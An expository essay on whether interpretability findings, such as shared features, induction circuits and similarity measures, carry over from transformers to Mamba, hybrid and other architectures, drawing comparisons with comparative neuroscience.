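The animal half of such a test has been done. *A multi-laboratory preclinical trial in rodents to assess treatment candidates* (2023) describes a randomized, blinded trial of stroke treatments across several laboratories. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the researchers dropped five of the six candidates during the trial. The sixth, uric acid, showed a benefit on the main measure, a test of which way a rodent turns in a corner, but not on the others.

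The human evidence on uric acid is inconclusive. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes an earlier trial that found no overall benefit in stroke patients but did find one among 45 patients whose doctors had also removed the clot mechanically. Their treatment resembles the rodent experiment, in which researchers block the artery and then reopen it. But the researchers chose this subgroup only after the trial, and *Key design elements of successful acute ischemic stroke treatment trials* notes that no later stroke trial has ever confirmed a benefit found this way. In 2025 researchers were planning a new trial in patients who have their clots removed. Even a clear success would be only one correct prediction, and it would not show whether the other five treatments, which were rejected in the animal trial, would also fail in people.

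## Experiments on shared mechanisms across neural network architectures

Researchers who test whether a finding from one artificial neural network holds in another can record every internal value in both networks, change any of them, and even move part of one network into the other. By contrast, when a drug works in mice but fails in patients, doctors can seldom look inside the patients' brains to find out why.

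### Transformers, state-space models and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it a little.

A transformer moves information between tokens by attention. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key for every token so far, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. The transformer can therefore use information from any earlier token, but the record it keeps grows with the length of the text.

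A state-space model such as Mamba has a fixed-size memory, called its state. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) explains that a Mamba layer updates its state one token at a time, so the state is a compressed summary of the text so far. This saves memory on long texts, but the model cannot retrieve details it did not store.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break a model's activations down into features, because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder has many more units than the layer it describes, and it learns to rebuild the layer's activations using only a few of its own units at a time. Many of these units respond to something identifiable, such as a digit or a closing bracket. However, the resulting features are not a fixed list of what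 the model has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting values often share fewer than half their features.

### Whether a method works and whether a conclusion holds

A method developed on transformers may work on another architecture even if none of the findings it produced hold there. Similarly, a microscope works on both fly and mouse eyes, however they are wired.

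Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several transformer methods to Mamba and to RWKV, another model with a fixed-size state, with varying success. One of these methods is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues improved the results of a 24-layer Mamba model by amplifying certain activations in layer 20. For other state-space models, they searched again for the layer to steer. Steering improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The search procedure transferred between models, but this is little evidence of a shared mechanism, because the procedure did not require the important layer to be the same in each.

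A method's failure is also hard to interpret. Mohan and colleagues removed activations that seemed to carry factual knowledge from Mamba and from GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size. Mamba then became worse at predicting all nine kinds of fact they tested, such as the capitals of countries, while GPT-2 became slightly or clearly better at seven. The researchers suggest that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in fewer places. But the procedure may have missed the parts of GPT-2 that hold the facts, and then the result would reflect the method rather than a difference between the architectures.

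### Universality among networks of one design

The search for shared features began with networks that classify images. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several networks with the same architecture but different random starting values, then matched units that responded similarly to the same pictures. Some features appeared reliably in several networks and others did not. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the hypothesis that different networks generally learn similar features. They considered it speculative but cited features, such as curve detectors, that they had found in several vision networks.

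In their review, Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality means that networks converge on the same algorithms, even if they encode information differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations converge too. The researchers find support for the weak version in features and circuits that recur across models. They find less support for the strong version because the evidence rests on overall similarity scores that have proved fragile.

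Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to test how many individual neurons recur across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. The models may still have learned many of the same things, because different models can represent the same thing with different combinations of neurons.

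Small networks that do arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can try to work out the whole algorithm. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic that includes combining two rotations of a shape. They concluded that all the networks used one general method, but that the components they learned, and the order in which they learned them, varied between training runs. According to Barez and colleagues, a second team argued in 2024 that this account of the method was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Researchers who have misdescribed an algorithm can also be wrong about whether two networks share it.

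Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found two different algorithms in networks that had learned the same task, modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 3. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds their angles. In the example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210, which add up to 450. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 90, the position of 3.

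The "Pizza" algorithm uses the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 7 and 8 and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lie on the same line through the centre of the circle, and both pairs add up to 3, so the network can get the answer from the line. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 3 and 9 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, but the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 10. A Pizza network therefore needs further circles on which it spaces the numbers differently. Its confidence in its answer also depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which helps researchers tell the algorithms apart. Small changes to a network's design or starting values could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used both at once.

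These networks give the same answers in different ways, much as the two sea slugs swim alike using different circuits. A difference between a transformer and Mamba can therefore be attributed to architecture only if it is larger than the difference between two transformers.

### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which were trained on the same text and split it into the same tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24.

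The researchers then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose responses had the highest Pearson correlation with its own. The correlation is 1 if two features rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if their responses have no linear relation. Suppose a Pythia feature responds to four tokens with strengths of 0, 0, 2 and 4. A Mamba feature with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with it, because only the scale differs. One with strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0.64, although it responds to the same two tokens.

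| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with different random starting values | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The first two rows show how well features can match when the architecture stays the same. Retraining Pythia lowered the average by 0.05, and changing to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.02. When Wang and colleagues matched single neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

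The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible partners in Mamba, compared with 294,912 in the retrained Pythia, and the best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates. Wang and colleagues also matched features in the opposite direction and drew the same conclusion.

A more important limitation is that the best matches were mostly simple. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but these features typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Any language model has to distinguish between tokens, so this similarity is weak evidence of a shared design, just as it is unsurprising that flies and mice both detect motion by comparing light at two points. Features that respond to a broader theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features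 might share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, as in the pair with a correlation of 0.64.

To allow for complexity, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia feature's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the retrained Pythia. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. This is good evidence that Pythia and Mamba represent much the same things, but it doesn't show how they compute these features or what they use them for. The researchers add that rare features that autoencoders fail to capture might differ more.

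In experiments comparing the transformer Pythia with Mamba, matching features lay at similar relative depths. Because Mamba has twice as many layers, a feature in Pythia's layer 3 most likely has its match near Mamba's layer 6. Researchers can use this to decide where in Mamba to start looking for a known transformer feature.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with features in Pythia-70M. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The best matches all scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after seeing this range. Two features that each activate on 100 tokens and share 52 of them score 52 ÷ 148 = 0.35, so they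 count as aligned even though 48 of the tokens that activate each feature don't activate the other.

The study also has no baseline for chance, which Nagaraj and colleagues leave to future work. Chance could raise the scores considerably. If one Pythia feature responded to every token, its score with any Mamba feature would equal the share of tokens that activate that Mamba feature. Mamba features that each responded to 40% of tokens would then all score at least 0.4, whatever they represented.

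Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details in one feature. In their example, a Mamba feature responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens and times in tables, while the matching Pythia feature responds only to the line break after a time. But this is a single pair, and their Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features while Pythia's had 32,768. As the researchers acknowledge, a smaller set may have to combine details that a larger one can separate. They also infer from the matches between features that transformer methods, including circuit analysis, probably transfer to state-space models. Matching features cannot show this, because circuit analysis depends on how a model connects its features.

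### The induction circuit

If a text contains the name "Marta Vogel" and "Marta" appears again later, a language model will usually predict "Vogel" next. The part of the model that continues repeated text in this way is called an induction circuit. In transformers, it consists mainly of two attention heads. At "Vogel", the first head attends to the previous token and marks the position of "Vogel" as following "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, the second head attends to the marked position and copies "Vogel" into the prediction.

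Mamba has no attention heads, but it combines tokens through its state and through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which parts of Mamba matter. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with "Vogel" replaced by another word. They then replaced one internal value in the first run with the corresponding value from the second, let the change spread only along chosen paths, and measured how much less the model favoured "Vogel".

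Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second "Marta" had the largest effect. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers hardly mattered. The researchers then replaced what enters the state of layer 17, one position at a time. If the text continues "Marta Vogel smiled", we would expect the model to store the name when it reads "Vogel", but it does so one token later:

| Token | What happens in layer 17 |
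|---|---|
| Marta | The convolution takes in "Marta". |
| Vogel | The convolution now covers both parts of the name, but the model does not yet store the link that it will use. |
| smiled | The convolution still covers both parts, and the model writes the link between them into its state. |
| Marta | The model uses the link in its state to predict "Vogel". |

Wang and colleagues confirmed the role of the convolution by replacing its inputs at "smiled". Changing the contribution of either "Marta" or "Vogel" had a large effect on the prediction. The researchers do not know why Mamba stores the link one token later than it could, but they saw the same delay in an early analysis of a different task.

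The two models therefore share an algorithm. Both link a token to the one before it, store the link, and look it up when the earlier token appears again. A researcher who knew only the transformer circuit could correctly predict that Mamba has a step that joins neighbouring tokens. But they would probably intervene at "Vogel" in layer 17 and find little effect, much as someone who knew only the octopus would look for the cuttlefish's changeable synapse in the wrong place. The comparison of the circuits is qualitative and covers one small model of each kind.

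A finding can also reappear in a different part of another network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studied the task of reading a string of 0s and 1s and reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read, at first give different strings different states. They then merge states that call for the same response, until only a few remain. The study found no clear merging in a transformer's hidden activations but found a similar pattern in its attention, so a check of the hidden activations alone would have suggested that the finding doesn't transfer.

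### Similar activity and different function

Features that respond to the same text can still affect a model's output differently. Suppose two models each have a feature that responds to question marks. In one model, the feature makes an answer more likely to follow, and in the other, it makes a new paragraph more likely. The features' activity would match perfectly, but steering them would have different effects.

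Mohan and colleagues report that the circuits of Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small have an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23, and that only 5% of features are transferable between the two models. In general, activation similarity measures how alike parts of two models are in how strongly they respond to the same inputs, and functional similarity measures how alike they are in what they do, for example in how the output changes when someone alters them.

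These numbers are a reason to test function directly, but they cannot support much more. They appear in two sentences of an appendix, without formulas, a baseline for chance, or a comparison between two transformers. The two scores, 0.78 and 0.23, are also on different scales, so they do not by themselves show that function differs more than activity does. Unlike the models that Wang and colleagues compared, Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small learned from different text, so some of the difference may come from training rather than architecture.

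### Moving parts between hybrid models

Researchers have run such tests on hybrid models, which combine a few attention layers with many recurrent layers, including state-space layers. Developers build hybrids partly because models without attention often struggle to retrieve exact details from earlier in a text. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) found that the usual explanation, the limited capacity of a fixed-size state, does not fully account for Mamba's failures when the question comes before the text.

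Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied two families of hybrid models, Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, which combine attention with recurrent layers. The two families' recurrent layers update their states by different rules. Each prompt listed eight pairs of words, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the partner of one word. Attention does the lookup, but the block of recurrent layers just before it builds the query that determines which pair to look up.

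The researchers showed this by giving Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same list but different questions. When they copied the block's output at the final token from the first run into the second, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Removing the block left accuracy at 100%, but this result was misleading because later attention layers could still find the answer without it. Removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B.

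Zeng and colleagues then replaced this block in one family with the block from the other. The families encode information differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps, which use weighted sums to convert one model's activations into the other's. They left both models' weights unchanged. As a control, they inserted the donor's block with its recurrent part switched off.

| Donor of the block | Receiver | Accuracy with no block | Accuracy with the recurrent part off | Accuracy with the full donor block |
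|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite4.0-1B | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite4.0-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite4.0-7B | 0% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite4.0-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 21% | 46% |

The first three replacements almost restored normal performance, and the control shows that the linear maps alone did not account for the recovery. The fourth replacement recovered only about a quarter of the loss. For that test, the researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its first lookup so that later layers could not compensate, which left an intact accuracy of 75%. Granite4.0-7B divides the job between two blocks separated by an attention layer, and the researchers inserted the blocks without that layer.

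This is stronger evidence of a shared function than matching activity would be, because the receiving model has to use the donor's block to get the answer right. But the experiment used only one artificial task, and both model families are hybrids in which recurrent layers have to supply a query to attention. The result does not show that a model built only from attention layers, or only from state-space layers, contains a similar block.

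### Close relatives that differ

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested twelve models, both transformers and hybrids, on questions that need two steps. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first work out "Alice" and then use the name to find "garden". The researchers copied the model's final-token activations from one story into another. They chose the stories so that the model's output would show whether the activations carried the name, a position in the list of facts, or a finished answer.

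In all five hybrid models, which alternate attention and recurrent layers, the step from the name to the place happened mainly at a layer with attention. In one of them, Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention, but those four accounted for 95% of this step on one version of the task. The other seven models gave the same result, but they aren't evidence for it because they have attention in every layer.

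A second finding held less widely. Hybrids have some recurrent layers after their last attention layer, and Kale and colleagues tested whether these can also retrieve a fact. They replaced the memory in those layers with one from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen. This raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden" in four of seven hybrids, but not in the other three. The increase was largest in Nemotron-H, where the odds rose by a factor of 2.7. The swap usually did not change the model's first choice, because attention had already made "garden" much more likely.

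One of those three, RecurrentGemma-9B, has a simpler kind of memory that may not allow this sort of lookup. But the other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nano-12B-v2, have the same kind of memory as models that showed the effect. Nano-9B-v2 did show it, although its developers made it by shrinking Nano-12B-v2 and training it to imitate the larger model. Even within Nemotron-H, the effect appeared when the answers were places but not when they were room numbers. As with the escape circuits of deer mice, how closely two models were related was a poor guide to whether they would share the effect.

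Mixture-of-experts models are another variation on the transformer and the hybrid. Instead of one large sub-network in a layer, they have many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates experiments because altering an activation in one layer can change which experts the model uses in later layers. It is then hard to separate the direct effect of the alteration from the effect of using different experts.

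Some findings still carry over between architectures. Granite4.0-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, and it worked well with a block from Qwen3.5-9B, which is not. However, Zeng and colleagues found that in two larger Qwen3.5 models, several blocks build the query together, and removing these blocks had different effects. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the 27-billion-parameter model, which has no experts, but fell to 34% in the 35-billion-parameter model, which has them. The experts might be the reason, but the two models also have different numbers of layers, and one pair of models is too few to tell.

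Diffusion language models differ even more from the most studied designs. They fill in tokens at many positions at once and refine them over several rounds. Barez and colleagues point out that many experiments measure how an intervention changes the model's prediction of the next token, which does not directly apply to a model that produces many tokens together. Researchers have begun to examine attention and internal representations in diffusion models, but the review concludes that researchers do not yet understand the mechanisms. They will have to adapt their methods to these models before they can test which conclusions hold.

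## How far the comparison with brains applies to neural networks

When biologists find the same mechanism in two animals, they ask whether both inherited it or each evolved it separately. Artificial networks can also inherit their mechanisms, but two networks without a common ancestor may still be alike because they learned from the same text in the same way.

### What plays the part of descent

Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an old one, that is, training it further on new material. The copy starts with all its parent's weights (the strengths of its connections), so most of what the two share is probably inherited. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that models in the same family share more traits. They took the traits from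 the models' labels and descriptions, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the models' circuits are alike. Descent also affects the text models produce. *PhyloLM* (2024) treats the tokens a model chooses in a given context like variants of a gene, and the family trees it builds from them recover known relationships between models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much shared ancestry matters when one model learns from another. They trained a "teacher" model to favour a particular animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained "student" models on those lists. Control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The researchers counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student.

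| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting values | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, but the same architecture | 19% | 0.8 points |
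| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin helps a preference pass between models but is not necessary. How much it helps depends on the models and the method. Among OLMo models, sharing training text helped slightly more than sharing starting values. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, teachers built from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage.

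*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. After training with a cat-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for unusually affected students, so they could detect weak effects that a smaller test might miss.

### Agreement without a common ancestor

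Separately trained models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed 33%. On a leaderboard with 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different developers and architectures.

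*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, so most of the correlation remains across families.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer design as causes. But forecasting errors would correlate even without these causes. If two forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both estimates are 70 percentage points too low, however the forecasters reached them.

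Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of a general principle than convergence between distant animals. If flies and mice evolved similar motion detectors separately, the problem of detecting motion is itself a likely reason for the similarity. Two language models have usually learned to predict the next token from much of the same text, with similar training methods. Any of these shared causes could explain their agreement, and adding more models that share them does not help rule them out, just as adding closely related animals would not rule out shared ancestry.

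One objection is that animals also share an environment, and text is a language model's environment. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow, and suggests that they resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data. But people wrote the text and organised it into human categories. If two models have a feature for legal language, this may only reflect how people write.

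With neural networks, researchers can at least vary the shared causes of a similarity one at a time, which nobody can do with evolutionary history. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that architecture, training and data all affected how closely vision models matched the brain. Even models trained on satellite images partly matched early visual areas. That match is better evidence of a general principle than agreement between two models trained on the same photographs.

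In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. The harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of limited size can do it. They prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no unnecessary units, and a linear map can convert one network's final layer into the other's, then their earlier layers must also match, down to single units. They conclude that convergence is probably inevitable.

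The theorem assumes that the two networks have similar layered designs and use nearly all their units for the task. Large language models may not meet the second condition. The theory fits the networks that learned clock arithmetic by two different algorithms, because an easy task should allow several solutions.

### What is easier to study in a network, and what is harder

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record and change any internal value, and they know the strength and sign of every connection, which a connectome often leaves out. They can search for the input that most activates a unit. Laboratories in different countries can also study the same network, which neuroscientists cannot do for long with a single mouse.

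Some image networks also repeat the same unit at every position in the picture. Olah estimates that one of them has about 1,000 distinct units for early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can also repeat a network's training with one thing changed, as Tang and colleagues did.

Even exact interventions can mislead researchers, because later layers may compensate for the part they remove. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that the amount of compensation varies with the input, and draw a similar warning from lesions in songbirds.

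Networks are also harder to study than brains in two ways. First, their designs change quickly. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from differences in how models behave. It traces a shift from models with separate parts for reading and writing text to models with a single part for both, and suggests that the Qwen and Gemma families have changed faster than Llama. Developers may replace a language model before anyone finishes mapping it, whereas a fruit fly's wiring stays much the same while someone maps it.

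The second is that researchers have no agreed list of a network's parts. Neuroscientists argue about cell types, but they agree that a neuron is a cell. A sparse autoencoder's features vary between training runs, though Hu and colleagues note that the broader patterns of activity that groups of features cover can be more stable. Separately trained networks also have no equivalent of a sea slug's identified neurons, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves a layer's function unchanged.

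### Three ways to measure similarity

When two networks have no matching parts, researchers often compare the activity of whole layers. Suppose network A has one unit for whether something is an animal and another for whether it is large, while network B has only the animal unit.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| House | −1 | 1 | −1 |
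| Coin | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between inputs within each network, then compares those distances across networks. The horse and the mouse are 2 apart in A but 0 apart in B. The horse and the coin are 2.83 apart in A and 2 apart in B. Across all six pairs of inputs, the correlation between A's distances and B's is 0.5.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts each unit's average response, which is already zero here. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the formula as

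CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the tables of responses, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each entry of XᵀY is the product of two units' responses, one from each network, summed over all inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For A and B, XᵀY has the entries 4 and 0, so CKA = 16 ÷ (√32 × 4) = 0.71.

Predictive regression uses weighted sums of one network's units to predict each unit in another. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units and network B has one, a copy of A's first. A's units predict B's perfectly. B's unit predicts A's first unit perfectly but explains none of the variation in the second, so its average score is 50%. In practice, researchers fit the weights on some inputs and test them on others.

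In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026), the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that a review found well over 30 such methods in use, and that some are nearly the same. RSA and CKA become equivalent if RSA includes a centring step. In the example, using squared distances and subtracting row and column averages from the distance tables raises RSA's score from 0.5 to 0.71. Williams also warns against confusing prediction with similarity. A large network's activity might predict a brain's well because the network contains the same information along with much else, while the brain's activity predicts the network's poorly.

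Similarity scores also need a baseline for chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that centered kernel alignment (CKA) rises with the number of units, even between unrelated networks, if researchers test too few inputs. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger models can seem to converge only because there are more pairs to search.

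To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's response to a horse might be compared with the other's response to a coin. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence that measures like CKA had shown then disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

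### Equal scores, different computations

Suppose network A adds the responses of its two units, giving an output of 2 for a horse, 0 for a mouse or a house, and −2 for a coin. Network C is a copy of A, except that its second unit responds ten times as strongly and its output divides that unit's response by ten before adding. A and C give the same output for every input, but their CKA is 0.71. A and B have the same CKA, even though B cannot tell a horse from a mouse. Regression distinguishes the two pairs, because only A and C predict each other perfectly. This is a good reason to follow Williams's advice to report several measures.

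Network D has the same two units as A but subtracts the second instead of adding it, so its output is highest for a mouse. RSA, CKA and regression score A and D as identical because they compare only the units' activity, not what the network does with it.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. The output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activity between the layers but not the output, since Q⁻¹ undoes Q. They could even choose weights that made a plot of this activity look like an elephant while the network still did its task. In simulations of nonlinear networks, they also found that activity could change while function stayed the same.

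But activity isn't always so free to vary. Braun and colleagues found that a network's activity has to reflect the task if the network must tolerate random changes in its own weights, but not if it must only tolerate noisy inputs.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that strict similarity of representations guarantees similarity of function. This seems to contradict these results, but the paper defines functional similarity by the information a layer preserves for a task. A and D preserve the same information about animals and size, so they count as similar by this definition, although they use the information differently.

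### Checks for carrying a finding to a new architecture

The animal cases suggest five checks for anyone who wants to apply a finding about one network to another.

1. State the level of description. The octopus's learning centre matched the insect's in overall layout but not in how its middle cells combine inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar demand of claims about networks, which nobody can assess without knowing what is being compared and what counts as the same.
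2. Name the rival mechanism and find a prediction that separates the two. Bats were informative about grid cells because, as Yartsev and colleagues explained, one class of models needed theta oscillations and the other did not. For a language model, the rival might be a different algorithm that gives the same answers.
3. Calibrate the diagnostic on a known case. Researchers tried their test for shifter cells on flies, whose wiring they knew, before using it on zebrafish. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) also used the fly's compass in this way, and its method correctly predicted balanced input from two groups of shifter cells. A network with a known circuit could serve the same purpose, and so could pairs of networks that should not match.
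4. Intervene in both systems. Sakurai and Katz found that two sea slugs swim alike with different circuits only by blocking and replacing synapses. In networks, researchers can change the matching part in each model and compare the effects on the output.
5. Report failures, including the models and settings in which the finding did not hold. Selective publication exaggerated how well stroke treatments work in animals, and a count of successful transfers between networks would mislead in the same way if researchers published only the successes.

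A finding that passes these checks in one new architecture may still fail in the next, but the researcher will know at which level it held and what evidence would count against it.

### Whether to import neuroscience's tools

Interpretability researchers have sometimes repeated neuroscience without meaning to. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that when they found units in image networks that detect curves at different angles, they retraced long-standing work on how the primate visual cortex responds to contours. Those who favour borrowing from neuroscience more deliberately hope to avoid repeating its mistakes too.

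Hu and colleagues take an example from the mouse motor cortex. Before a movement, neurons on both sides of the brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time. The two sides could therefore back each other up, and permanently silencing only one side might have hidden this. Similarly, if two attention heads can each perform a function, someone who removes heads one at a time could miss that function.

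*A Path Already Walked* proposes eight ways to study transformers using methods from network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a graph of connected parts. For each, it states what result would count as a failure. It reports no experiments on transformers and does not assume that findings about brains will carry over.

The Transmitter's *Trading places* doubts that neuroscience's tools work well enough for either brains or neural networks. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. There are about a million possible combinations of neurons to silence in a circuit of 20, and about 10³⁰ in a circuit of 100. An intervention can also seem to show that a function resides in one part of a network when changes elsewhere can produce the same effect. A simplified description of a network's activity can fit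 the data researchers used to make it but fail on new data.

Some neuroscientists also have little interest in the exchange. At Cosyne 2026, a large neuroscience conference, Olah asked the audience to help explain language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, reports that the audience applauded an openly hostile question. The attendee agreed that language models are easier to study than brains, but thought many researchers who have stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals, however intelligent other systems are.

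Researchers have traced the induction circuit in small transformers and much of its counterpart in Mamba, so the worst-case results do not show that every circuit is out of reach. The objection is stronger against methods that assign a function to a part after a single intervention. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trying neuroscience's tools on artificial networks to find out which ones deserve trust before relying on them in brains. If a tool cannot find a mechanism in a network where researchers can inspect every weight, there is little reason to trust it in a mouse brain.
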